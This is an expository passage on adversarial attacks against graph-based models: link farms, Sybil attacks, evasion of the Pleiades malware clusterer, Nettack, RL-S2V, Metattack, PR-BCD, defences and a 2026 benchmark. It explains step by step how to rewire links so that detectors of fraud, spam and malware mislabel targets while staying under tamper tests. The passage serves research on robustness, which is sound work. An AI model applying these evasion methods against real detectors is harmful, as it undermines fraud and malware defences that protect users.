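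Most studies also measure how many people see the target item, but an attacker cares about sales. In *Attacking Recommender Systems*, Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007) proposed a way to weigh an attacker's gains against the cost of inserting ratings. If IndirectAD's best result held for everyone on a site with a million users, 1,000 fake accounts would put the item in front of about 11,400 people, or roughly 11 per account. The attack would be worthwhile only if the profit from the few who bought the item exceeded the cost of creating the accounts and keeping them from being deleted.

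## When attacks on graph models began to be studied

Attacks on graph neural networks date from 2018, five years after Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep image classifiers. Attacks that work by changing links are much older, so the study of attacks on graph models could be dated earlier if it includes systems that do not learn from data. By 2005 researchers had worked out how spammers should arrange links between web pages to mislead a search engine. In 2013 two researchers modelled an attack on a classifier of linked objects, but their attacker could not change the links. A 2017 attack on a system that clusters internet traffic did change links.

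### Link farms, fake identities and clusters

A graph is a set of nodes with links, also called edges, between some of them. On the web the nodes are pages, and search engines treat a link to a page as a sign of its quality. PageRank, one of the methods behind Google's rankings, gives page i the score

pᵢ = c Σ pⱼ / out(j) + (1 − c) / N

The sum runs over the pages j that link to page i, out(j) is the number of links on page j, and N is the total number of pages. The constant c is usually between 0.85 and 0.95. The score is roughly the probability of finding a person on page i if that person mostly follows random links and occasionally jumps to a random page.

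Anyone who can create pages can also create links. A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise the score of one target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, assumed a spammer who controls the target and k "boosting" pages, and who can plant some links elsewhere, for example on an unmoderated bulletin board. They proved that the target scores highest when every boosting page links to the target and nothing else, the target links back to at least one boosting page, and all the planted links lead to the target. Without planted links, the target's score is then

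(ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and 100 boosting pages, this is about 46/N, or roughly 310 times the score of a page that nobody links to. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that spammers already used all the techniques they analysed.

Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2011), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, studied a weaker attacker, who controls the outgoing links of some pages but not the page to be promoted. They had presented an early version at a workshop in 2005. Their examples were "Google bombs", such as the one that made the US president's biography the top result for "miserable failure". Some of these needed as few as 25 links. The best plan is again for every attacking page to link only to the promoted page. If c is 0.85, ten attacking pages in a small network cut off from the rest of the web raise the promoted page's score 9.5-fold, but only 4.6-fold if they also all link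 to one another. Leaving out the links between attacking pages also makes them look unrelated. Adalı and colleagues also found the best "disguised" attack, in which no attacking page links directly to the promoted page.

The attacker in Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) creates nodes rather than links. Peer-to-peer systems guard against faulty or hostile computers by relying on several at once, which fails if one attacker poses as many computers. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, this attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Later defences used social networks to detect fake identities. They assumed that few links connect fake identities to honest users, which gave attackers a reason to acquire such links.

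Neither PageRank nor these peer-to-peer systems fitted parameters to examples, so the attackers exploited a formula or a protocol rather than anything a model had learned. A learned model came in with Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*. Collective classification labels a set of linked objects together. In the simple version they used, the total score of a labelling is

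Σ (evidence from each object's attributes) + Σ (a bonus for each link whose two ends share a label)

and the classifier picks the labelling with the highest total. Linked objects influence each other's labels, so a spammer who rewrites one page may also change how the classifier labels its neighbours. Lowd had earlier studied attacks on spam filters, which judge each message separately.

Torkamani and Lowd assumed an attacker who can change up to a fixed number of yes-or-no attributes anywhere in the graph, such as whether a page contains a certain word. They trained the classifier against the worst such change and could find the optimal weights in polynomial time. In a research report on the same work, Torkamani (2013) mentioned link farms and spam comments as motivation. But their attacker cannot add or remove links, so the work is better described as a defence for linked data than as an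 attack on a graph.

In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) attacked Pleiades, a commercial system that detects malware, by changing the links in its graph. Some malware finds its controllers by generating long lists of domain names and looking up each one. Most of these lookups fail because the names do not exist. Pleiades builds a graph that links each computer to the domains it failed to find, clusters domains that the same computers looked up, and uses a classifier to match each cluster to a family of malware.

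The attacker controls only the infected computers and can change only which domains they look up. In one attack, each infected computer also looks up a harmless-looking decoy for every domain the malware needs. The decoys have the same links as the real domains, so they join the same cluster and cause classification errors. In the other attack, fewer infected computers look up the same domain, so the cluster breaks up. The attacker then loses some of the connections that keep the infected computers under control.

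Chen and colleagues rebuilt Pleiades and tested it on 12 days of traffic from a telecommunications company, covering about 262,000 computers a day. The classifier mislabelled one of 267 malware clusters before the attack and all of them after the attackers added decoys. Even attackers who knew only their own infected computers and public information could make 84% of clusters too noisy to use. Simple defences cut that share to 0.2%. The team also found real but unsuccessful evasion attempts in the traffic.

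### How a graph neural network labels a node

A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. In node classification, the model learns from the papers whose topics are known and predicts the topics of the rest.

The main target of the 2018 attacks was the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2016. Each layer computes

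H′ = σ(Â H W)

H is a table with one row of numbers per node, and in the first layer those numbers are the node's features. Multiplying by Â replaces each row with a weighted sum of the node's own row and its neighbours' rows. The weight between nodes u and v is 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where d is a node's number of links plus one. W contains the learned parameters, which are the same for every node, and σ is usually a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The standard GCN has two such layers, so a node's predicted label depends on everything up to two links away.

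The weak point is easier to see in a simplified version that gives each node a single score, takes the plain average of a node and its neighbours, and labels the node by the sign of the result. Suppose a node and its two neighbours each score +1. The average is 1. An attacker now links the node to four others that score −1, and the average becomes

(3 − 4) / 7 = −1/7

The label flips, although nobody has changed the node's own features. Three links would only have produced a tie. In general, flipping the label of a node whose d neighbours all agree with it takes d + 2 hostile links, which bring the average to −1/(2d + 3).

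The attacker could also remove links. Removing both original neighbours and adding two hostile ones also takes four changes, but it gives (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3, which is a more decisive error. A real GCN weights links unequally. A node with two links gives a weight of about 0.41 to a neighbour with one link, but about 0.06 to a neighbour with 100. Other things being equal, an attacker therefore gains more by adding links to nodes that have few.

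### Why the methods for images did not carry over

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, noted that it was hard to predict how links would affect robustness. Neighbours might protect a node, because an attacker has to outweigh all of them, or they might spread the damage from one altered node to many others. Their attack, Nettack, had to account for several differences between graphs and images.

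A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a link is either present or absent. A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, so it can misjudge the effect of adding a whole link. In the simplified example, let the strength of the first hostile link rise from 0 to a. The average is then (3 − a)/(3 + a), and its gradient at a = 0 predicts a fall of 0.67 for a full link, while the actual fall is 0.5. For four links, the gradient predicts a fall of 2.67, while the actual fall is 1.14. Zügner and colleagues found that on a real graph the gradient sometimes had the wrong sign.

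Researchers needed a different definition of an unnoticeable change for graphs, because nobody can check a large graph by eye. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for images because a person can compare the original and altered pictures, but a drawing of a network with thousands of links looks like a tangle both before and after the change.

Graph models are also trained differently from image classifiers, which usually finish training before they receive the attacker's picture. In node classification, the model usually trains on the same graph it will label, including the unlabelled nodes and their links. An attacker who changes a link therefore also changes the training data, and the model may learn different parameters. Zügner and colleagues concluded that ordinary evasion attacks, which assume fixed parameters, are unrealistic for this task. A realistic attack is a form of poisoning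 and poses the same kind of nested optimisation problem as earlier poisoning attacks.

Graphs also give attackers an opportunity that images do not, because an attacker who cannot change an account may be able to hijack its friends' accounts and change those instead.

### What Nettack allows the attacker to change

Nettack is designed to change the label of one target node. The attacker controls a set of attacker nodes and may change only their features and links. In a direct attack, the target is itself the attacker node, as when a fraudster edits their own profile. In an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node, so the attacker can affect it only through other nodes.

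The budget Δ limits the total number of changes:

(features changed) + (links added or removed) ≤ Δ

In the main experiments, the attacker's budget Δ was the target's number of links plus two. Zügner and colleagues chose this because nodes with many links are harder to attack. The budget is generous, since it is exactly the number of links that overturned a unanimous neighbourhood in the simplified example. In their version of Cora, a network of machine learning papers, the average paper has 5.7 links, so the attacker could make almost eight changes.

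They considered a budget alone insufficient, because a few changes can still look odd, and added two tests to keep the altered graph realistic.

The test for links examines the degree distribution, which describes how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, with the share of nodes that have x links proportional to x^(−α). The exponent can be estimated as

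α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) )

where the sum runs over the n nodes with at least d_min links and dᵢ is the number of links of node i. The test estimates one exponent for the original graph, one for the altered graph and one for both together. If ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a power law fits the data, the test statistic is

Λ = 2 [ ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(both together) ]

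Λ is near zero when a single exponent describes both graphs about as well as two separate ones. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004, a threshold so strict that 95% of pairs of samples from the same power law would fail it. A conventional significance test would find a difference only above 3.84. Zügner and colleagues chose the stricter threshold because they reasoned that someone looking for tampering would rather investigate many false alarms than miss a real attack.

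However, the strict threshold applies to the whole graph, so one paper can go from two citations to six while the overall distribution hardly changes. Later researchers questioned whether this test and its companion reflect what a defender would notice.

The companion test, for features, stops the attacker from adding words to a paper that do not belong with the words already there. It uses a second graph, in which two words are linked if they have ever appeared in the same paper. A random step on this graph starts at one of the paper's words, chosen at random, and moves to a random word linked to it. The attacker may add a word only if the chance of reaching it in this way is more than half of the highest chance any word could have. Removing a word is always allowed because it creates no new combination.

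Suppose a paper contains only "bayesian", which has appeared with four other words, and "approach", which has appeared with 100. A word linked to both would have a chance of ½(1/4 + 1/100) = 0.13, and the threshold is half that, 0.065. If "inference" has appeared only with "bayesian", its chance is 0.125 and the attacker may add it. If "chemical" has appeared only with "approach", its chance is 0.005 and the test rejects it, because a link to a word that appears with almost everything counts for little.

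On Cora, the test changed which words Nettack added to papers. Without it, the words added most often included "david" for papers on neural networks and "chemical" for papers on probabilistic models. With the test, Nettack's additions to papers on neural networks included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which many such papers already contained.

### How Nettack chooses the changes

Zügner and colleagues avoided the nested problem by using a surrogate, a GCN without the nonlinear function σ. Its two layers then collapse into one expression,

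Â² X W

where X is the table of features and W a single table of learned weights. Each row gives one node's scores for the possible labels. The attacker trains the surrogate once on the unaltered graph and then keeps W fixed. For target v with original label c₀, the attacker wants to raise

L = (highest score of v for any label other than c₀) − (score of v for c₀)

When L becomes positive, the surrogate mislabels the target.

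Nettack uses a greedy search. It computes what L would be after each permitted change to a single link or feature, makes the change that gives the highest value, and repeats until the budget runs out. After each change it checks which links the degree test still permits. Greedy search can miss a pair of changes that work well only together, but it avoids the inaccurate gradients because it calculates the exact effect of each link on the surrogate.

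Zügner and colleagues avoided the slow step of multiplying the whole table Â by itself for each trial. Changing one link affects only a few entries of Â², and only nodes within two links of the target matter, so they derived a formula that updates each relevant entry in constant time. They derived a similar shortcut for the degree test. The effect of changing a feature is even easier to compute, because the surrogate's scores are linear in X once the competing label is fixed.

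Finally, they trained an ordinary GCN from scratch on the altered graph and checked whether it mislabelled the target. The attack succeeds only if it transfers from the simple surrogate to a nonlinear network with newly trained parameters.

### How well Nettack worked

Zügner and colleagues chose the targets from test nodes that the surrogate had labelled correctly. For each of five random splits of the data, they took the 10 nodes with the widest margin between the right label and the next best, the 10 with the narrowest margin, and 20 others at random. They attacked each target separately. The table shows the share of targets that a retrained GCN labelled correctly in the citation networks Cora and Citeseer and in a network of political blogs.

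| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Fast gradient sign method, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to nodes with other labels | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, through neighbours only | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The fall from 0.90 to 0.01 on Cora is an average over separate attacks, each aimed at a single paper, so it does not mean that the network mislabelled 99% of the papers in one altered graph. The choice of targets matters less than it might seem, because even if all the targets still labelled correctly came from the randomly chosen half, they made up no more than about 3% of that half.

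The comparison between Nettack and the fast gradient sign method partly undermines the argument that gradients are poorly suited to graphs. Zügner and colleagues adapted the fast gradient sign method, an image attack, so that every link stayed either present or absent. It did almost as well as Nettack on both citation networks. It did much worse only on the political blogs, where even random links were more effective.

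For the influencer attack, they picked five of the target's neighbours at random as attacker nodes. This reduced correct classification on Cora only to 0.67, so an attacker who was free to add random links to the target itself did slightly better than an optimised attack through its neighbours. The simplified example helps to explain why. Suppose the network averages twice, like a GCN with two layers, and the attacker can add links only to the target's two neighbours, which have no other links. If each neighbour gains m links to nodes that score −1, its score after the first averaging is (2 − m)/(2 + m), while the target still scores 1. The target's final score is

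[ 1 + 2(2 − m)/(2 + m) ] / 3

which becomes negative only when m is at least 7. The attacker needs 14 links instead of four. If only one of the neighbours is under the attacker's control, no number of links is enough, because the target's own score and the other neighbour always outweigh it.

The direct attack also transferred to other types of model. On Cora, the share of targets classified correctly fell from 84% to 17% for column networks and from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk, which ignores features and learns a list of numbers for each node from random walks. The influencer attack was less consistent, and on the political blogs DeepWalk's accuracy on the targets rose from 63% to 91% after the attack.

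Attacks could work with only part of the graph. When Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only the 10% of Cora nearest to the target, direct attacks still did significant damage. Influencer attacks needed more changes and about 75% of the graph.

### Learning to attack by trial and error

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, considered an attacker who may see only the labels a trained classifier returns. The attacker changes links but not features. Because the classifier does not retrain, this is an evasion attack and avoids the nested problem that Nettack was designed to handle.

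Their main method, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. At each step the program sees the current graph and the target and adds or removes one link. After m changes it receives a reward of +1 if the classifier is wrong and −1 if it is right. The program learns a function Q that estimates the final reward for each possible action,

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′

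where s is the current state, a the action, r the immediate reward and s′ the resulting state. Every reward before the last step is zero, so Q has to reveal which early changes make a later success possible.

The version of Cora used in these experiments has 2,708 nodes, which gives over seven million ordered pairs. RL-S2V therefore picks one end of the link first and then the other, so it scores only about 5,400 nodes for each link. Q is itself a graph neural network, so after training on some graphs or targets it can be used on new ones without querying the classifier again.

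Dai and colleagues also defined an acceptable change differently, as one that leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a program can compute that answer, it can check this directly. Otherwise, the attacker may change only a few links, all between nodes that are already close to each other. They reasoned from friendship networks, where adding or dropping many friends quickly looks suspicious, as does befriending someone with whom one has no friends in common. Nettack's degree test would not stop an attacker from linking the target to distant nodes.

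An exact check was possible in one experiment, which used 15,000 artificial graphs. The classifier had to determine whether each graph consisted of one, two or three separate pieces, which a simple program can count. For graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, one version of the classifier was right 97.5% of the time before the attack and 58.7% after it. On new graphs, with no further access to the classifier, the attack still reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 58.0%. In one case, adding a link inside a graph that was already in one piece made the classifier label it as two. That label is indisputably wrong, which can rarely be said of a classifier's answer on an altered citation network.

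In the node classification experiments, the attacker could delete only one link, which had to be within two steps of the target. The experiments used the three citation networks and a day of transactions from an online shop, with 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards. On the shop data, a GCN had to spot abnormal transactions. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the result of trying every permitted deletion.

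| Data | No attack | Random deletion | Gradient | RL-S2V | Best possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 67.6 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Pubmed | 79.9 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| Shop transactions | 88.7 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 85.2 |

RL-S2V came within about one point of the best possible attack in every case. An attack that deleted the link with the most harmful gradient did too, except on the shop transactions, where it was 1.1 points short. Gradients were much less useful for attacking classifiers of whole graphs. Dai and colleagues suggested that this is because the classifier adds up all the nodes' numbers at the end, which makes the gradients for most links similar.

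These losses of 3 to 10 points can't be compared directly with Nettack's larger ones, because the experiments measured different things. Nettack could make several changes, including additions, to targets that the surrogate had labelled correctly, whereas RL-S2V could delete only one link, and its starting accuracy included nodes that the GCN already got wrong. Dai and colleagues noted that two changes would reduce accuracy to 60% or lower. But they considered two deletions too many for nodes with so few links, because the correct label might change, and most of Nettack's attacks would not count as small by that standard.

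They also tried a cheap defence, deleting random links during training. On Cora, accuracy under RL-S2V rose only from 71.2% to 72.8%.

### Which study was the first?

Zügner and colleagues called their work the first study of attacks on attributed graphs, which are graphs whose nodes have features. They also wrote that nobody had studied manipulation of the links between instances. The second claim is hard to accept, because link farms and the attack on Pleiades came earlier. They cited Chen and colleagues, but described that work as measuring the effect of added noise, without a principled way of generating attacks. That description understates the work. Chen and colleagues designed the decoys to copy the malware's own links, compared attackers with different levels of knowledge, and measured how much each attack burdened the attacker.

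Attacks on graph neural networks date from 2018, if the term means networks that combine the features of neighbouring nodes layer by layer. A looser definition would move the date to 2017, when Chen and colleagues also attacked a version of Pleiades that used node2vec. Node2vec learns a list of numbers for each node from random walks and does not combine features in this way, but Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, count it as a graph neural network method.

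Priority between the two 2018 papers is harder to settle. Dai and colleagues wrote that the robustness of graph models had received little attention but did not claim to be first, and they described Nettack as parallel work. Zügner and colleagues called RL-S2V the second approach and said it came out after theirs. Both papers appeared at conferences that summer, so the teams must have worked at the same time, and a few weeks' difference in publication is weak evidence of who had the idea first.

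Their narrower claims are better supported. Nettack appears to be the first poisoning attack on neural networks for attributed graphs, and it introduced the statistical definition of an unnoticeable change. Dai and colleagues attacked classifiers of whole graphs as well as of nodes. Zügner and colleagues objected that RL-S2V only deletes links in node classification. The experiments did only delete links, but the method can also add them, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes. The attacks on graph-based recommenders described earlier also date from 2018.

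The number of papers also suggests that the subject began to grow quickly in 2018. Wang and Gong cited ten earlier studies of attacks on machine learning with graphs, three of them from before 2018. Sun, Dou and colleagues published the first version of their survey, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, in 2018, and a later version counted more than a hundred papers from the previous three years.

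Researchers studied link attacks on some older graph models only after studying them on newer ones. Companies were already using one older method, collective classification, to find malware and fraudulent accounts when Wang and Gong published the first systematic study of attacks that change the links it relies on. Their attack takes into account that some links are harder to change than others, since connecting two fake accounts is easier than compromising a real user. In many tests, the share of the attacker's nodes that escaped detection rose from zero to over 90%, and the attack worked when the attacker knew 20% of the graph. Nettack was more effective against GCNs, but Wang and Gong's attack did better against collective classification and the other graph neural network methods they tried. In 2020 Zhou and Vorobeychik, in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*,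 designed a defence against changed links for the type of model that Torkamani and Lowd had protected only against changed attributes.

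## How well the findings on graph attacks and defences hold up

Nettack could change the label of one chosen node at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced an attack, which became known as Metattack, meant to lower a model's accuracy on all the unlabelled nodes at once by changing a small share of the links before training.

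### Lowering accuracy across a whole graph

Engineers fix some numbers before training starts, such as the size of each training step, and tune these "hyperparameters" by checking how well the trained model does. Metattack treats the graph itself as a hyperparameter and tunes it to make the trained model worse. This tackles directly the nested problem that Nettack had avoided. If A is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair, each training step has the form

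θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(θₜ; A)

where θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size and L for the training loss. The final parameters depend on A through every step. The attacker applies the chain rule backwards through 100 steps to get a "meta-gradient", which estimates how the loss after training would change if a given link became slightly stronger or weaker. The attacker then adds or deletes the one link with the largest estimated effect, trains again from new random parameters, and repeats until the budget runs out.

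The attacker does not know the correct labels of the unlabelled nodes, so it first predicts them with a model trained on the clean graph. It then tries to make the predictions of later models differ from these. The attacker does not know the victim's model either, so it uses a surrogate much like Nettack's. Its changes must pass Nettack's degree test and may not remove any node's last link. The table shows the share of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified when the attacker could change 5% of the links.

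| Data | Links changed | No attack | Random changes | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | about 400 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Citeseer | about 190 | 28.5% | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| Political blogs | about 840 | 6.4% | 11.2% | 22.5% |

On Citeseer, the attacked GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignores the links. Most of Metattack's changes joined nodes with different labels. The random changes in the table also joined such nodes and separated nodes with the same label, using true labels that Metattack lacked, but they did far less harm. Joining nodes with different labels therefore does not explain the damage, and Zügner and Günnemann left open what makes the chosen links so destructive.

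The attack does its damage during training. After the attacker had altered 25% of the links in Cora-ML, a GCN trained on the clean graph still labelled 83% of nodes correctly, compared with 85% before. A GCN trained on the altered graph was right only about half the time, even when it labelled the clean graph. An operator who trained on a trusted copy of the graph would therefore lose little accuracy to these particular changes, though an attacker could choose others to target an already trained model.

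### Graphs with millions of nodes

An attack that needs a gradient for every pair of nodes runs out of memory on large graphs. Storing one number per pair takes 1.6 gigabytes for a graph of 20,000 nodes and 24 terabytes for one of 2.4 million. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with an attack called PR-BCD, which considers only a random block of pairs at a time. PR-BCD gives each pair in the block a probability of being changed, and uses the gradient to raise the probabilities of harmful changes. It then lowers all the probabilities until the expected number of changes fits the budget, and replaces pairs whose probability has dropped to zero with new random ones. Finally, it draws a set of changes from the probabilities.

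Geisler and colleagues also found that earlier attacks on whole graphs had wasted much of their budget. Most of them raised the average of the usual training loss. Suppose there are two labels, and the right one trails by 5 points at one node and leads by 0.1 at another. The loss rises about twice as fast if the attacker works on the first node, which is already wrong, as on the second, which is about to flip. They replaced the loss with

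tanh(highest score of a wrong label − score of the right label)

which is steep near zero and almost flat elsewhere, so the attack concentrates on nodes near the boundary. Better losses could double the strength of an attack.

On a network of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links, or more than a million, brought accuracy below 60%, roughly what a model achieves without the graph. On a citation network of 111 million papers, attacks on single papers that could change up to a quarter of the paper's links succeeded about 90% of the time. The attacker in these single-paper attacks knew the graph, the model and the labels, so the results show a worst case.

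### The main kinds of defence

Some defences try to remove the attacker's changes from the graph. Attackers tend to link nodes that have little in common, so Jaccard-GCN deletes links between dissimilar nodes before training. In a citation graph, it divides the number of words two papers share by the number that appear in either. Two papers with ten words each and one in common score 1/19, or about 0.05, and lose their link if the threshold is higher. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside each layer of the network. SVD-GCN keeps only the broad pattern of links and discards the fine detail, where Nettack's changes mostly lie.

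Robust aggregation changes how a node combines its neighbours' values. If a node and its two neighbours each have a value of +1 and an attacker adds a neighbour with −10, the average drops to −1.75 but the median stays at +1. The Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues is a weighted average that gives less weight to values far from the median. An attacker who controls less than half of the values cannot move it arbitrarily far. A node with two links has three honest values, counting its own, so an attacker reaches half by adding three links, and Nettack's budget allows four.

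Changing 10% of Cora-ML's links cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and that of a network using the Soft Median from 82.4% to 75.2%. The attacker had chosen these changes using an ordinary GCN. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) tested an earlier version of the Soft Median in the same way, partly so that a defence could not appear strong just by masking its gradients. However, the attacks in such a test are not designed to beat the defence.

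Adversarial training, the most durable defence for images, has received less scrutiny on graphs. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, left it out of their tests because it must start from a clean graph, which the victim of a poisoning attack usually does not have.

Certificates exist for graph models too. In 2020 Aleksandar Bojchevski and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing by adding and deleting links at random instead of adding noise to pixels. The probabilities of adding and deleting a link have to differ, because almost all pairs of nodes have no link. Adding each missing link in Cora-ML with a probability of 1% would create about 39,000 links, nearly five times the number of real ones. Classifying many altered copies of a large graph is also slow, and Geisler and colleagues doubted that the method would work on their larger graphs.

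### Attacks designed for each defence

By 2022 most published defences for graph models had been tested only against attacks built for an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN). In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) classified 49 defences and tested seven against adaptive attacks, designed for each one. They chose the seven before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited defence of each type, and tuned each to be as robust as they could make it without losing accuracy on clean data.

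Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to break, since the attacker only has to choose links that pass the similarity test. SVD-GCN took three days. Its filter made the gradients unstable, so the researchers computed them using weights that estimate how much of each new link would survive the filter. Links to nodes that already had many links worked particularly well. Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML then brought SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%.

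Adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN, and most of the others did about as well as one. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and the Soft Median kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their designers had reported. Geisler and colleagues had already tested the Soft Median with adaptive attacks, but the new attacks still lowered the estimate of its robustness.

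For attacks on the whole graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how far a model's accuracy stays above that of a classifier that ignores the links, over a range of budgets. The 40% refers to this margin, not to points of accuracy. If the classifier is right 72% of the time, a fall in the model's accuracy from 82% to 78% removes 40% of the margin. The study used only two small citation networks for its main tests and left out adversarial training. Still, it undermines the claims of much of the earlier literature, as adaptive attacks had done for image defences. Unlike with image models, the more accurate models also tended to be more robust.

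### When a change alters the right answer

All these results count a changed prediction as an error. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) argued that many of the permitted changes to the graph also change the correct label. Stephan Günnemann, a co-author, had helped to design Nettack and its test for unnoticeable changes. That test protects the degree distribution (how many links the nodes have), which gives little information about what the links mean. If A is linked to B and C to D, an attacker can link A to D and C to B instead without changing any node's number of links. Repeating this swap could rewire the entire graph and leave the distribution the same.

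One study used artificial graphs generated from a known rule so that the right label could be determined after a change. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, each assigned at random to one of two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not. A node's features also depend on its class, and a number K sets how far apart the two classes' features are, in standard deviations. Because the rule is known, the most probable class of any node can be calculated from its features and links. A change counts as adversarial only if it changes the model's label but not the most probable class.

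A class A node might have two links, both to class A nodes. Each link is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the node belongs to A as if it belongs to B, so together they favour A by about 18 to 1. The evidence from the links it lacks nearly cancels out. Nettack's budget for this node is four changes. Four new links to class B nodes favour B by 4.2⁴ to 1, so the odds including the original links are about 18 to 1 for B. The node's features may still favour A, so the table gives the share of such nodes whose most probable class becomes B, calculated from the rule.

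| Links to class B added | Odds from the links alone | Weak features (K = 1) | Strong features (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 to 1 for A | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | Even | 31% | 7% |
| 3 | 4.2 to 1 for B | 83% | 15% |
| 4 | 18 to 1 for B | 99% | 29% |

With weak features, almost every such node should change its label after four links. The simple averaging classifier described earlier also changed its label at exactly four, so a test that counts this as a failure penalises the best available answer. Across all nodes, Gosch and colleagues found that changing up to two more links than the node has could change the most probable class for 99.4% of nodes at K = 1, 51.7% at K = 3 and 9.1% at K = 5. At K = 1, one changed link was enough for 9.1% of nodes.

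The argument depends on what "the right label" means. If an attacker takes over an honest account and connects it to fraudulent ones, the account has become fraudulent, and a model that still labels it honest is wrong. But a fraudster who links an account to honest customers is still a fraudster, even if the account now looks more likely to be honest. A model that clears the account makes a harmful error, even though no model could reliably avoid it using those features and links alone. The critique therefore shows that some measured failures are not defects of the model, though they can still do harm.

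Gosch and colleagues also identified the opposite problem, "over-robustness", in which a model keeps its prediction after the correct label has changed. At K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's number of links, over-robustness accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% against Nettack. Using the known labels of neighbouring nodes when making predictions reduced the first figure to 20.9%. On the real Cora-ML network, the prediction for a typical paper with one link stayed the same after more than ten changes by a weak attack. The rule that generated this network is unknown, so Gosch and colleagues could only conjecture that the most stable predictions were over-robust. Model rankings stayed the same when the attack was strong, so these results do not overturn earlier comparisons between models.

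### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues tested whether the published rankings of attacks hold when every attack is tested under the same conditions. They reported 453,461 training runs, although their breakdown adds up to about 433,000. Nearly four-fifths of the runs were for choosing model settings, a step many earlier studies had skipped. The rest tested six published attacks and a simple baseline on six datasets, allowing each attack to change between one and five links. The attacker knew the graph and the training labels but not the victim's model or its defence.

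Earlier studies had mostly chosen targets as Nettack did, by the model's confidence and without regard to how many links a node had. For each test, Ngo and colleagues chose 50 correctly labelled nodes: ten with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the widest confidence margin, ten with the narrowest, and ten at random. Including targets chosen by number of links lowered the attacks' success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 15 on PubMed. On Cora, the three strongest attacks fooled undefended models on 88% of nodes with one link, 31% of those with ten and 18% of those with fifteen.

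Nodes with few links are easier to attack partly because a fixed budget of changes affects a larger share of their links. Five new links outnumber the existing ones on a node that has one, but add only a tenth to a node that has fifty. When Mujkanovic and colleagues let the budget grow with the number of links, the attacks succeeded on nearly all of their targets. The nodes that are easiest to attack with a fixed budget are also the ones whose correct label is most likely to change, so the high success rates on them are the hardest to interpret.

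Several rankings changed:

- Nettack was still the strongest attack overall on citation networks, where linked nodes tend to share a label. On two networks of Wikipedia pages, where they mostly do not, it came second to last. With one change it fooled a GCN on 1.9% of targets in one of these networks, compared with 69.9% for PR-BCD.
- FGA, a simple attack that flips the links with the largest gradients, came second on the citation networks and first on the Wikipedia pages.
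- On a network of 169,000 papers, an attack called SGA, which searches only the area around the target, beat PR-BCD at every budget. With five changes it fooled a GCN on 58.7% of targets, against 39.3%.

The last result is the opposite of what Geisler and colleagues found on the same network. In their test, with a budget of a quarter of each node's links, PR-BCD succeeded on 92% of targets and SGA on 58%. They ran PR-BCD directly on the victim's model, while the benchmark ran it on a surrogate. The budgets and targets also differed, so neither result settles which attack is better. Only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished on this network within the 120-hour limit.

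The baseline beat every published attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models on the citation networks, even though it uses no gradients and no surrogate model. To add a link, it picks some nodes at random and connects the target to whichever of them has the most links. Defences that look for traces of known attacks may be poor at catching other kinds.

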